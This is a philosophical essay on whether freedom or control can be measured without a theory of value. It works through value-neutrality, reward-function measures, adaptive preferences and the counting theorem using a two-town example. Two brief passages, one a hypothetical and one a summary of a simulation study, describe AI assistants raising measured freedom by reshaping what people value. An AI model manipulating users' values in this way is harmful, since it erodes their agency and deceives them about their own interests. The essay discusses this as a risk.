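# Can freedom or control be measured without a theory of value?

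## Option sets, reward functions and three senses of neutrality

A measure of freedom is a rule that ranks people, or the situations they are in, by how free they are. Political philosophers and welfare economists have proposed many such rules over the past few decades, and researchers who study artificial agents have proposed related rules for control, the degree to which an agent's choices determine what happens. Ordinary political talk seems to need such a measure. People say that a new law has left citizens less free, or that one country is freer than another, and political theorists have called for the most extensive liberty, for equal liberty, or for a sufficient amount of it for everyone. These claims make sense only if freedom comes in degrees. *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), an interview of the political philosopher Ian Carter by Annalisa Costella, discusses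 how rarely anyone had examined that assumption when Carter took it up. His *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) was the first book-length treatment of the problem.

Anyone who proposes a measure of freedom has to decide what counts towards it and how much. If good options are to count for more than bad ones, the measure needs a theory of value, an account of which outcomes or ways of life are good and how good they are. These accounts differ between moral and religious traditions, so a measure that relies on one will look partisan to people who hold another. This is a reason to ask whether anyone could measure freedom or control without such an account.

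### Two towns and some terms

Suppose two towns hold a feast day. Town A offers its residents only a pilgrimage, while town B offers a concert and a trade fair. Nobody can reach the other town in time. Anyone in either town can stay at home, but this does not count as something on offer. Which town leaves its residents freer? Town B offers more options, but a devout resident there cannot go on a pilgrimage, the only thing she would care to do that day. A wool merchant in town A has no fair where he can sell his wool.

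An agent's *option set* is the set of alternatives open to them at a time. In town A it is {pilgrimage}, and in town B it is {concert, fair}. Some authors call it an "opportunity set", "liberty set" or "menu". A *measure* is a rule that ranks or scores option sets, or whole situations, by how much freedom or control they give. A score can carry more information than a ranking. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, asks for a procedure that assigns real numbers to individuals so that relations between the numbers (their order, differences and ratios) correspond to relations between the individuals' degrees of freedom. Suppose a measure assigns 3 to one person and 6 to another. If only the order is meaningful, 3 and 600 would have done equally well, and we learn only that the second person is freer, which is enough for much political argument. If the ratios are meaningful too,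 the second person is twice as free.

People who disagree about how to measure freedom usually disagree about what freedom is, so the task is not to find a better instrument, and more data about the two towns would not resolve their disagreement. Cote contrasts this with measuring inflation, where economists agree that they want to know how much prices rise but disagree about how to average over different baskets of goods.

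Rankings of option sets also cover only part of what people care about when they talk about freedom. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Cote follows here, distinguished an opportunity aspect, which concerns what a person can actually achieve, from a process aspect, which concerns the procedure of free choice and the absence of interference. The question about the feast day belongs to the opportunity aspect. If the council of town B had bullied people into going to the fair, the complaint would be about process, and the option set alone would not reveal the bullying.

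The remaining terms come from the mathematical study of decisions. A *state* is a description of how things stand at a moment, in as much detail as the problem requires, such as "at the fair, in the rain, wool unsold". An action takes the agent from one state to another, and chance sometimes affects which state results. A *policy* is a rule specifying what the agent does in each state, such as "go to the concert if the morning is dry, and to the fair if it is wet". A *goal* is a set of states, and the agent achieves it by reaching any one of them. The merchant's goal might contain every state in which he has sold his wool, whatever the weather.

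A goal divides states into those that meet it and those that don't, while a *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is by some standard. A devout standard might give 10 for having made the pilgrimage and 1 each for having been to the concert or the fair. A commercial standard might give 0 for the pilgrimage, 2 for the concert and 10 for the fair. Both are reward functions, since the definition doesn't restrict where the numbers come from. The *true reward function* is the one that somebody takes to be right, which can mean that it represents what the agent wants, what the agent would want on reflection, or what is in fact good. The devout resident's wishes may differ from the real worth of pilgrimages, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them to use.

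Control depends on more than the list of options. Suppose the buses in town B are so unreliable that a resident who sets out for the concert ends up at the fair half the time. Both events are still open to her, but her choice now has less influence on where she spends the day.

### What "without a theory of value" can mean

In 2015 Carter distinguished three properties that writers on freedom had tended to conflate, and he explains them again in the interview with Costella. A concept is *value-free* if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms. It is *value-neutral* if it does not imply that any one position in a given set of ethical positions is superior to the others. It is *value-independent* if one can justify its definition on explanatory grounds alone, without appeal to ethical considerations. Carter and Costella stress that a concept either is value-free or is not, whereas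 value-neutrality is always relative to a set of positions and comes in degrees, depending on the size of the set.

*Ethical detachment in defining freedom* (van der Bijl, 2019), a master's thesis on Carter's distinction, discusses several of Carter's own examples. Hillel Steiner, a left-libertarian philosopher, holds that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action would make doing it impossible. This definition contains no evaluative terms, so the concept is value-free. But van der Bijl denies that it is value-neutral, because Steiner uses it as the foundation of his own theory of justice. John Rawls's idea of justice as equal liberty is value-neutral but not value-free. Its definition is evaluative, but people with otherwise different ethical outlooks can share it, and using it does not commit them to ranking one of those outlooks above the rest. The concept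 of a lion is value-independent, since a zoologist can justify defining lions by their DNA and anatomy without any ethical premise.

The line between evaluative and descriptive words is less sharp than this suggests. "Cruel" and "generous" always carry an assessment, but "slobber" describes a way of eating and may or may not also condemn it, depending on who is speaking. Van der Bijl adds that the same is true of "mother", which most people use as a plain description but a convinced anti-natalist, who thinks it wrong to have children, may not. So whether a definition is value-free can depend on the ethical outlook of the person using it, and not only on what its words mean. This is a small worry for most proposed measures of freedom, since their key words are ones like "action", "possible" and "prevent".

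Value-neutrality has its own weakness, which is that a definition can be neutral between some positions and not others. The political theorist Felix Oppenheim defined social freedom so that one person makes another unfree to do something by making it either impossible or punishable. Carter treats this definition as value-free and also as value-neutral, because socialists and libertarians can both use it and then argue about which unfreedoms are objectionable. But Steiner does not accept that the threat of punishment makes a person unfree, and van der Bijl objects that the definition is neutral only among theories that have already adopted it. Carter can reply that value-neutrality, as he defines it, requires neutrality only towards a stated set of positions, never towards all of them. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that anyone who calls a measure neutral has to say which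 positions it is neutral between. A measure might be neutral between the pilgrim, the concert-goer and the merchant but not towards an ascetic who holds that a town with fewer distractions leaves its people freer.

Measuring freedom without presupposing a theory of value could therefore mean any of three things. The rule "count the events on the town's list" is value-free, since its definition contains no evaluative term. It is harder to say whether the rule is neutral between residents. The devout resident may object that giving a pilgrimage the same weight as a fair misjudges their worth, and a defender of the rule will answer that counting them equally does not imply that they are equally valuable. The defender must also justify counting events rather than seats or hours of entertainment. If the justification is that people ought to choose for themselves how to spend a feast day, and that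 events are what they choose between, the rule is still value-free but not value-independent, because the case for it rests on an ethical premise.

The towns also show that a measure of freedom can be value-free without being neutral. The rule "count the shrines a resident can reach on foot" contains no evaluative language, but as a measure of freedom it would plainly favour the devout. A value-free definition is therefore not enough to satisfy people who object to a measure because moral and religious views disagree about what is good, since they are asking for neutrality.

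These terms are not used consistently in the literature. Carter told Costella that he used to call his own measure "value-neutral" and would now call it "value-free". Yet Radoilska, in *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence*, quotes a passage from Carter's 1999 book in which he declines to call judgements about degrees of freedom value-neutral, because whoever makes them already treats freedom as valuable. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer uses "value-independent" much as Carter does, but he calls a thesis "value-neutral" when one can check whether it holds without making any ethical judgement, which is closer to what Carter now means by "value-free". On Kramer's usage, a measure of overall freedom like Carter's is value-neutral but not value-independent. People can carry out the measurement without making ethical judgements, but they choose to do so because they value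 freedom.

Radoilska finds a further ambiguity in Kramer's term. On a narrow reading, a description is neutral if it involves no judgement about the particular value being measured. On a wide reading, which she thinks Kramer intends, it must not draw on any moral value at all. A measure that counted the things a person could do without wronging anybody would be neutral only in the narrow sense. It involves no judgement about whether freedom is good, but applying it requires a judgement about what wrongs people.

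Some philosophers doubt that a political concept can be detached from ethics. Ronald Dworkin held that freedom, like justice, makes sense only within a system of values, and that those who claim to define it from outside morality are deceiving themselves. His own definition of liberty, the possibility of doing what one could do in an ideally egalitarian society, is heavily evaluative. Van der Bijl takes Carter to agree with Dworkin that no concept of freedom could be wholly value-independent. Carter is more guarded, and says in the interview that he has taken no stance on whether value-independent political concepts are possible or desirable. Even if Dworkin is right that a concept of freedom can be justified only within a system of values, it does not follow that every definition of freedom must contain evaluative words, because one can have ethical reasons for wanting a definition without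 any.

### Specific and non-specific value

Carter explains why we might want to measure a person's overall freedom, rather than just ask whether she is free to do the things that matter, by distinguishing two senses of possessing freedom. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, Carter (1995) says that a person can be free to do a particular thing and can also have a certain amount of freedom. He later attached a kind of value to each. The *specific value* of a freedom is the worth of being free to do one particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross the street. The *non-specific value* of freedom is the worth of having freedom as such, whatever it is freedom to do. Kramer calls the latter "content-independent" value.

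Suppose the council of town B cancels the concert. The wool merchant's cousin, who lives there, dislikes music and would have spent the day at the fair anyway. If freedom has only specific value, and the freedom to attend the concert had none for her, then she has lost nothing. If freedom also has non-specific value, she has lost something, though perhaps not much. Her tastes might have changed, she might have been wrong about music, or it might simply be better to go to the fair having had an alternative. Freedom need not be valuable entirely in itself to have non-specific value. It could be a means to other goods, such as discovery, even if no one can say which particular freedom will lead to them, just as money is useful on a long journey even if travellers don't know what they will need to buy.

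Carter and Costella then trace Carter's argument for a value-free measure. If freedom is valuable as such, the value of a set of freedoms depends partly on how much freedom it contains. There must therefore be such an amount, which Carter calls overall freedom and takes to be an aggregate of the person's specific freedoms. One must also be able to determine that amount without first asking how valuable each specific freedom is, since otherwise the measurement would only restate the specific value of those freedoms. Carter thinks that whether a person has a specific freedom is also independent of its value, so whether a resident of town A is free to join the pilgrimage does not depend on whether pilgrimages are worth joining.

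The argument depends on its starting point, which *The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects. The paper holds that the value of the actions a person is free to perform fully explains why freedom matters. The merchant's freedom to attend the fair enables him to trade there, and trading there is worth something, but his freedom adds no further value of its own. Anyone who accepts this has little use for a measure of overall freedom. Whether the amount of freedom is separate from its worth remains in dispute.

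### Why want a neutral measure?

Liberals typically hold that a state should not make its citizens less free without good reason. A state that follows this principle must assess how every policy affects liberty, so it needs some way of ranking option sets. Many liberals also want the state to stay out of at least some of its citizens' disagreements about value. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, combines these two commitments. He calls a state's action neutral among certain citizens, concerning certain disputes, if it does not treat those citizens differently on the basis of those disputes. If at least some policies that affect liberty should be neutral in this way over a substantial range of disputes, the state needs a ranking of option sets that is itself more or less neutral over that range.

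Garnett lists five reasons that liberals have given for wanting this, largely derived from John Stuart Mill. The first is fallibility. The state may be mistaken about what is good, and if the authorities who compare towns A and B overrate pilgrimages, a ranking that builds in their opinion will carry their mistake into policy. The second, knowledge, applies even where the authorities are right, because on Mill's view a true judgement about value does not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice as well as in theory. The third is progress, the idea that everybody benefits when individuals try out ways of living that others think misguided. The fourth is autonomy, by which he means the idea that acting on one's own judgements of value is an essential part of a flourishing life. The fifth is reciprocity, the principle that nobody may demand that others submit to force for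 reasons they reasonably reject, since nobody would accept the same demand in return.

These reasons are themselves values, or rest on values. The appeal to autonomy is a claim about what a good life contains. The appeal to progress assumes that discoveries about how to live are worth the failed experiments, and reciprocity is a moral principle about the use of force. Even the fact of human fallibility gives a reason for neutrality only if it matters whether people end up with what is really good. So anyone who adopts a measure of freedom for one of these five reasons has given up value-independence, though the measure may still be value-free in its definition and neutral between the pilgrim and the merchant. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that any measure can be as neutral as such reasons require.

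Garnett distinguishes *first-level neutrality*, which is neutrality about the disputes themselves, such as whether a pilgrimage is a better use of a day than a concert, from *second-level neutrality*, which is neutrality about the justification for being neutral on the first level. A council might refuse to rank pilgrimages against concerts because it believes that an autonomous life is the best kind. That council is neutral at the first level but not at the second, since a monk who has vowed obedience can reject its ideal of life. The philosopher Charles Larmore called the alternative "a neutral justification of neutrality". In a long-running dispute about the state, "political" liberals seek such a justification, while "comprehensive" liberals think it unnecessary or unobtainable. Garnett takes no side, though he allows that some of the five reasons may be neutral with respect to some disputes.

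Second-level neutrality is a weaker requirement than value-independence. A justification can appeal to a moral principle and still be neutral at the second level if all parties to the dispute accept that principle. If the monk and the merchant both agree that nobody should be coerced on grounds he can reasonably reject, a council that appeals to this principle of reciprocity does not take sides between them, even though it appeals to an ethical value.

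How neutral a measure should be depends on how strong the five reasons for neutrality are. Garnett imagines an extreme anti-perfectionist who treats them as decisive, and so lets no judgement about the worth of particular freedoms affect the ranking. Kramer, writing about fallibility, thinks this goes too far. People sometimes misjudge which freedoms are important, but they very often get it right, so the risk of error is a reason to judge cautiously rather than never to judge. Garnett agrees that the reasons have limits, and holds that only substantive argument about their merits can determine how much they should count against people's existing beliefs about the worth of particular freedoms. He also imagines an extreme perfectionist who gives the reasons no weight. She thinks a measure of how valuable a person's option set is should count the valuable freedoms in proportion to their value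 and ignore the rest.

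## Measuring freedom by the true reward function

A simpler rule than the extreme perfectionist's scores an option set by its best member alone. If S is the option set and R is the true reward function, the score is

F(S) = the largest R(x) among the options x in S.

Economists call this number the indirect utility of the set, though "best-member measure" describes it better. The same quantity appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rehn (2021) writes V*(s) for the reward an agent in state s can expect if it follows the best policy. When each option leads to one certain result, V* is the reward of the best option.

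Suppose a believer gives the pilgrimage 10 and the concert and the fair 1 each, while a secular resident gives the pilgrimage 1, the concert 8 and the fair 5. Town A scores 10 and town B scores 1 by the believer's numbers, but town A scores 1 and town B scores 8 by the secular resident's. Both have applied the measure correctly, yet they disagree about which town leaves its residents freer. A council that wants to publish a single ranking has to decide whose numbers are the true ones, which means deciding whether a pilgrimage is worth more than a concert, and that is what the residents disagree about. It could average the two residents' scores instead, but then it would have to decide how much weight each resident gets.

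The measure partly accounts for control. With the unreliable buses in town B, the secular resident who sets out for the concert has an expected reward of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so her score falls from 8 to 6.5. The believer's score stays at 1 because she assigns both events the same reward. A loss of control therefore lowers the score only when it lowers the agent's expected reward.

Options below the best one do not affect the score. If the council cancels the fair, town B still scores 8 for the secular resident, and it would still score 8 if the council forbade her to stay at home. A ruler who knew what each subject liked best could abolish every alternative to it without making anyone less free by this measure. Anyone who thinks that freedom has non-specific value will therefore reject the measure, whichever reward function is true.

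### Why let values into the measure at all?

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1959) described negative freedom, the sense in which people normally call someone free to the degree that nobody interferes with what he does. He thought these degrees could be compared between countries. The European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) quotes his judgement that the average Swede of 1958 was a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania. Most readers will agree with this judgement, but it is harder to say what makes it true.

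Charles Taylor, in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), used Albania to argue that the number of interferences does not determine which of two countries is freer. Albania's communist government had banned religion, and Britain's had not. But Albania had very few traffic lights, while drivers in London had to stop at them every day. Only some Londoners worshipped in public, and most of those did so once a week. An apologist for the Albanian government could therefore claim that British traffic lights restricted more acts than the Albanian ban on religion did, and that Albania was the freer country. Taylor expected his readers to find this absurd because religious practice matters far more to people than an uninterrupted drive. On his view, we can't compare the freedom of two societies without judging which human purposes are significant.

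This is the best argument for putting a reward function into the measure, and anyone who proposes a measure without values has to answer it. But it does not show that the best-member measure is the right one. A rule that multiplied each freedom by its importance and added up the results would also rank Britain above Albania, and so would many others. The example also depends on a judgement that almost everyone shares. A Londoner who never prays can see that a ban on worship is worse than a red light, so her reward function and the believer's rank the two countries in the same order. The residents of the two towns do not agree this much, so Taylor's example does not help us decide between them.

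Amartya Sen came to a similar conclusion in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to rank alternatives for individuals and groups. He objected to rules that merely count options, arguing that the extent of a person's freedom cannot be separated from her preferences. Suppose town B adds an afternoon in the stocks, open to volunteers. Residents then have one more option, but it would be strange to call them noticeably freer. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) credits Sen's papers of 1988 to 1991 with starting a large body of work that ranks option sets by the subjective value of what they contain.

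Neither Taylor nor Sen shows where the values should come from, and each of the three readings of "true" has its own difficulties.

### Actual wants

If "true" means "what this person wants", the measure is value-free in Carter's sense, because what someone wants is a psychological fact and an economist can score the towns without using any evaluative term. The measure also seems to avoid the religious dispute, since it can be true both that town A leaves the believer freer and that town B leaves the secular resident freer. But we can then no longer say which town leaves its residents freer. The believer may still object, too. She does not think that a pilgrimage is worth 10 because she wants to go on one, so a measure that makes its worth depend on her wanting it is not neutral towards her view of what makes things good.

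Berlin raised a more famous objection to his own earlier definition of freedom. If freedom is the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants, then a slave who stops wanting what he cannot have becomes free. Suppose a slave values serving his master at 1 and leaving at 10, but can only serve. His score is 1. If he comes to value serving at 10 and leaving at 1, his score rises to 10, although he still cannot leave. Berlin added that on this definition one could free people by conditioning them to lose the desires one had decided not to satisfy.

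Costella discusses a version of this problem that she calls the challenge from adaptive preferences, abbreviated CAP. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob adapts, so that he now prefers farming. His option set was C₁ = {doctor, farmer} and is now C₂ = {farmer}. Costella ranks the two sets with a rule from Puppe and Xu (2010), which says that S offers at least as much freedom as T if and only if

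#(E(S ∪ T) ∩ S) ≥ #(E(S ∪ T) ∩ T).

Here # means "the number of members in", and E(S ∪ T) contains the *essential* options of the two sets combined, those whose loss would reduce freedom. If the essential options are the ones the person likes best, this rule gives the same order as the best-member measure except where several options tie for first place. By Bob's original preferences, only "doctor" is essential, and only C₁ contains it, so C₁ offers more freedom. By his adapted preferences, only "farmer" is essential. Both sets contain it, so they tie, and the ban appears not to have reduced his freedom.

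Most political philosophers think that a sound ranking would put C₁ above C₂ both before and after Bob adapts. Some disagree, arguing that Stoics and Buddhists who deliberately give up their desires achieve a kind of liberation. Carter answers that liberals would not want to call this state freedom, because doing so could hide serious oppression.

One way to avoid the problem of the contented slave is to define freedom without reference to preferences. In *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, Carter and Kramer (2008) defend what they call the pure negative conception, which Steiner shares. On this conception, only prevention by other people makes a person unfree. The slave's change of heart therefore doesn't make him free, since his master would still stop him from leaving.

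Dowding and van Hees (2007), in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, had argued that preference-free definitions lead to counterintuitive results of their own. As Carter and Kramer report it, their central claim was that a pure negative theory must allow a person's preferences in themselves to help determine how free she is. Preferences might matter in this way because we test whether someone is free to do a thing she has no wish to do by asking whether she would succeed if she tried. A person who tries usually wants to succeed, and other people may respond to what she wants. Suppose the steward of the fair in town B admits everyone except people who are keen to sell wool. The merchant's cousin has no interest in wool and can walk in. If she became keen to sell some, the steward would turn her away, and she would lose a freedom because her wants had changed.

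Carter and Kramer reply by distinguishing direct from indirect dependence on preferences. The steward's fair is most naturally a case of indirect dependence, because the cousin's new interest makes her less free only by changing what the steward would do. They regard this kind as unavoidable and unobjectionable. They consider direct dependence unacceptable, where her freedom would change merely because her wants did, while everyone else's conduct stayed the same. The distinction seems to answer the objection from the contented slave, because his contentment doesn't change how his master acts. If the master noticed it and stopped guarding the gate, the slave would be able to leave, and it would be reasonable to call him freer.

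The reply concerns which freedoms a person has, but does not yet provide a way to add them up. In *Counterfactual success again*, their 2008 response, Dowding and van Hees say they want a conception of freedom that will eventually let researchers compare groups within a society, and one society with another. A theorist who leaves preferences out of the definition still has to find another way to make those comparisons, and deal with Taylor's traffic lights in doing so.

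Costella keeps preferences in the ranking but changes their role. She argues that having other options is valuable partly because people express who they are by rejecting some of them. An option adds to this self-expressive value if the person can compare it with her favourite option, is not indifferent between the two, and does not find it "dominatedly worse". An option is dominatedly worse if it is worse than the favourite on every concern relevant to the choice. For Bob, being beaten to death is dominatedly worse than a fulfilling life, so rejecting it does not add to his self-expression. Rejecting medicine does, because on the main philosophical accounts of adaptation, Bob has changed only the weight he gives to his various concerns, or has deceived himself about the result, and medicine is still better on some of those concerns. If the essential options are the ones that add to self-expression,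 C₁ contains two and C₂ contains one, both before and after he adapts, so the ban has made him less free.

This answers CAP, but the rule is no longer the best-member measure. Suppose the believer gives the pilgrimage 10 and still has one minor concern, a liking for company, that favours the concert and the fair. All three events are then essential. Town B contains two of them and town A contains one, so town B would rank as freer for her on self-expression alone, although it lacks the event she cares about most. Costella does not claim that freedom consists only of self-expression, and a fuller ranking could give the pilgrimage extra weight. But the repair gives weight to options other than the favourite, and the more weight they get, the less the ranking reflects what made Taylor's example persuasive.

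Costella also acknowledges that nobody can measure self-expressive value in a value-neutral way, since it depends on the person's own values, and that her proposal does not deal with deeper kinds of adaptation. A conservative society may shape a woman's concerns so thoroughly that she ranks a miniskirt below a long dress on every one of them. The miniskirt is then dominatedly worse for her, so its availability adds nothing to her self-expression, though it may well add to her freedom.

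### Finding out what people want, and changing it

Even if actual wants were the right standard, someone would have to discover what they are. The usual evidence is behaviour, which fits more than one reward function. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function by watching what it does. A reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. They add that one can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

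Suppose an observer in town B sees a resident go to the concert every year. Her choices fit values of 1, 8 and 5 for pilgrimage, concert and fair. They also fit 100, 8 and 5, since she has never had the chance to go on a pilgrimage. Town B scores 8 either way, but town A scores 1 with the first set of values and 100 with the second. If she values everything at zero, the towns tie. The observer could learn more by offering her a pilgrimage, and Abel and colleagues note that such interventions can help. Otherwise he needs another way to choose between the reward functions that fit, such as preferring simple ones. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that simplicity is not enough when people may be irrational. A resident who loves concerts and chooses well behaves the same as one who hates concerts and consistently chooses badly. To tell them apart, the observer must assume something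 about how a resident's choices relate to her good.

Using the measure as a target creates a more practical problem. An assistant asked to raise the believer's score in town B could organise a pilgrimage, which would raise it from 1 to 10. It could also persuade her that the fair is the best day of the year, and if she came to give the fair 10, her score would rise by the same amount. Berlin's remark about conditioning applies here unchanged.

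Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI assistants could reduce people's agency without anyone designing them to. They simulated people who took recommendations from assistants that were truthful, did not coerce anyone, and tried to serve the person's intentions. When the assistants could also affect what the simulated people valued, their goals changed drastically, even where the assistants' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The environments were very simple, so the simulations show that this process is possible, but not how large its effect would be in real life. They conclude that designers should treat preserving human agency as an objective separate from reward, and suggest fixed limits on how far an assistant may influence people's values.

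The forum post *Freedom Is All We Need*, by contrast, defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values, and proposes that advanced AI systems should maximise the sum of how free everyone feels. Its author recognises that a system might find it easier to persuade people that they are free, or to drug them, than to free them, and so would require it always to answer questions truthfully. This would rule out some manipulation, but an assistant could still describe the fair truthfully and with great enthusiasm until the believer stopped missing her pilgrimage.

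### Wants on reflection

If actual wants are too easy to distort, the true reward function might instead represent what a person would want after thinking it over properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who turns left and right through a town with nobody stopping him. He seems free, but he is addicted to cigarettes and is rushing to the tobacconist, even though this will make him miss an appointment that matters to him. He actually wants to go to the tobacconist, but on reflection he would rather keep the appointment.

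The best-member measure gives the driver an unexpectedly high score, because both roads are open and his best option by his reflective reward function is the appointment. V* is the reward of the best available policy, whether or not the agent follows it. Someone who thinks the addiction makes the driver unfree could say that the appointment is not really open to an addict, or could score the policy the driver actually follows. Scoring the actual policy makes freedom depend on how well people choose, which is close to Taylor's position. Taylor held that people can be mistaken about their own purposes, and that fear or false beliefs can obstruct them as effectively as a locked gate.

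Economists have tried to use reflective wants more modestly, ranking option sets by the preferences a person could reasonably hold. Costella reviews these attempts, which define reasonableness by an objective standard, by the preferences the person might have in future, or by those common in her society or social group. None of these definitions is generally accepted. In 2019, Constanze Binder proposed starting from the person's own identities or deeper values. One option ranks above another only if all of these values rank it at least as high, and the reasonable preferences are all the complete and consistent orderings that agree with this partial ranking.

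A devout wool merchant has two identities. As a believer, he ranks the pilgrimage first and is indifferent between the concert and the fair. As a trader, he ranks the fair first, then the concert, then the pilgrimage. The only comparison common to both rankings is that the fair is at least as good as the concert. Some of his reasonable preferences therefore put the pilgrimage first and others put the fair first, but none puts the concert first. If an option is essential when it comes first in at least one of these orderings, each town contains one essential option and the towns tie. Nobody has to decide whether he is more truly a believer or a trader, but someone must know what his identities are and how he ranks the events under each. Costella doubts that people know this much about themselves or that an outside observer could reliably find it out.

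A further problem is that reflection may not settle the dispute between the residents. If the believer is still devout after reflecting and the secular resident still prefers music, the towns still have no common ranking. Or proper reflection might require full information. A fully informed person would know whether God exists and cares about pilgrimages, so the council would have to take a position on those questions to say what either resident would want. It could leave religious facts out of the information it imagines people to have, but the believer would then complain, with some justification, that it had left out the most important facts.

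### What is in fact good

If the true reward function represents the real worth of each option, regardless of what anyone wants, the measure takes a side by definition. If the believer is right about pilgrimages, town A scores 10 and town B scores 1 for everybody. The secular resident would then be much freer in town A, even though she would spend the day at home there. If the secular resident is right, the believer is freer in town B. An objective theory can also hold that pilgrimages and concerts are equally good, in which case the towns tie, provided that the theory gives the fair no higher score. But both residents may reject this equality, so the theory takes a third position in their dispute.

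A perfectionist may reply that if one view of the good is correct, a measure built on it is correct too, even if some people disagree. This is a fair answer to someone who claims that such a measure must be false. But it doesn't help a council that needs a ranking its residents can accept, and it doesn't solve the problem of fallibility.

Berlin worried about how people would use such a measure. The essay *Freedom Properly Understood* quotes his warning about theories that identify freedom with what a person's "real" self would choose. He wrote that someone who accepts such a theory is in a position to ignore people's actual wishes and to "bully, oppress, torture them" on behalf of their real selves, confident that the true goal of man must be identical with his freedom. The warning also applies to reflective wants if someone other than the agent decides what the agent would want on reflection.

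Suppose town B adds a pilgrimage to its concert and its fair, and the council then bans the concert and the fair. If the council uses the best-member measure and takes the believer's numbers to be objectively true, the town scores 10 both before and after the ban. The secular resident has lost the two events she wanted, but her measured freedom is unchanged. A perfectionist who uses this measure may still think the ban is wrong for other reasons, but she cannot object that it makes anyone less free. Taylor's argument does not commit him to this result, because he can hold that significance matters without holding that only the best option counts.

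### Two measures that move in opposite directions

Agreement on the true reward function would still leave open how to get from rewards to freedom. Rehn, who wants to explain what people mean in everyday speech when they call a choice free, proposes a quantity that he calls *value freedom*. "Value" here refers to an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and has nothing to do with moral values. Let Q(a) be the estimate for action a. Rehn turns the estimates into probabilities with the softmax function,

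P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / (the sum of exp(Q(b)) over all available actions b),

which gives better actions higher probabilities. Value freedom is the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −(the sum of P(a) log₂ P(a) over all available actions a).

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer would be about the choice. It is highest when all actions look equally good, and close to zero when one is clearly the best.

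If two actions are equally good, each has a probability of 0.5 and value freedom is 1 bit. If one becomes better by 2 units, the probabilities change to about 0.88 and 0.12, and value freedom falls to about 0.53 bits, while the best-member score rises by 2. The agent has therefore become less free by the first measure and more free by the second, even though both use the same reward function.

Applied to the towns, they disagree about the believer.

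| | Believer in town A | Believer in town B | Secular resident in town A | Secular resident in town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-member score | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Value freedom, in bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |

Both residents have zero value freedom in town A, because it offers only one event. In town B, the believer has the highest possible value freedom for a choice between two actions, because she cares equally little about both. The secular resident has much less, because she is quite likely to choose the concert.

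Rehn's examples make this seem less strange. If a friend invites someone sitting on a lawn to raise an arm, that person is free to do so or not. Someone at the edge of a cliff is not free if a stranger threatens to push him off unless he raises his arm, because keeping it down has become far worse than raising it. Large rewards can also reduce freedom. A voter is less free if she faces prison for choosing the wrong candidate, and also if she will receive a fortune for choosing the right one. Rehn cites an experiment by Deutschländer (2017) in which people judged that a person who was indifferent to the consequences of a choice was maximally free. The best-member measure cannot capture this kind of pressure, and by that measure the bribe makes the voter freer.

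But value freedom depends only on the differences between options, so it is also 1 bit when the two are equally terrible. Rehn accepts this, and says that a person who must choose between plague and cholera is in a bad position but still free to choose. He suggests that people call such a choice unfree because they imagine a third option with neither disease. Sen would presumably see the example as a reason to reject the measure.

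The size of the units also matters, as Rehn notes in passing. Doubling every number in the reward function leaves the agent's preferences and every ranking by the best-member measure unchanged, but it widens the gap from 2 to 4 and lowers value freedom from 0.53 bits to about 0.13.

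## Counting options and measuring physical possibilities

Counting options needs no reward function. Town A lists one event and town B lists two, so by a simple count town B's residents are freer, and neither the believer nor the secular resident has to say what any event is worth. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that this rule, which looks too crude to take seriously, follows from three conditions that look reasonable at first sight.

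### A theorem about counting

Let S ≽ T mean that option set S offers at least as much freedom as T, S ≻ T that it offers more, and S ~ T that the two offer the same amount. The list of all possible options is finite, and the ranking is transitive, so if S ≽ T and T ≽ U, then S ≽ U. The three conditions, or axioms, are these:

- *Indifference between single-option sets:* {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone who can do only one thing has no choice, whatever that thing is.
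- *Strict monotonicity:* {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options x and y. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence:* if x is in neither S nor T, then S ≽ T if and only if S ∪ {x} ≽ T ∪ {x}. Giving two people the same new option does not change which of them is freer.

The theorem is that only one ranking satisfies all three: S ≽ T if and only if #S ≥ #T, where #S is again the number of members in S.

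For the two towns, indifference implies {pilgrimage} ~ {concert}, and strict monotonicity implies {concert, fair} ≻ {concert}. By transitivity, {concert, fair} ≻ {pilgrimage}, so town B's residents are freer.

Comparing larger sets requires independence. Suppose a third town offers a pilgrimage and a play. Adding the play to both sides of {pilgrimage} ~ {concert} gives {pilgrimage, play} ~ {concert, play}. Adding the concert to both sides of {play} ~ {fair} gives {concert, play} ~ {concert, fair}. The third town therefore ties with town B. Exchanging options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie. Independence also implies that a set ranks higher when it gains an option. For example, adding the play to both sides of {concert, fair} ≻ {concert} gives {concert, fair, play} ≻ {concert, play}. If S is larger than T, we can remove options from S until it is the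 same size as T. The reduced set ties with T, and S ranks above the reduced set, so S ranks above T.

Foster (2010) points out in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* that the axioms imply that every pair of option sets is comparable, though the proof does not assume it. Someone who doubts that the towns can be ranked at all would therefore have to give up the doubt or reject an axiom.

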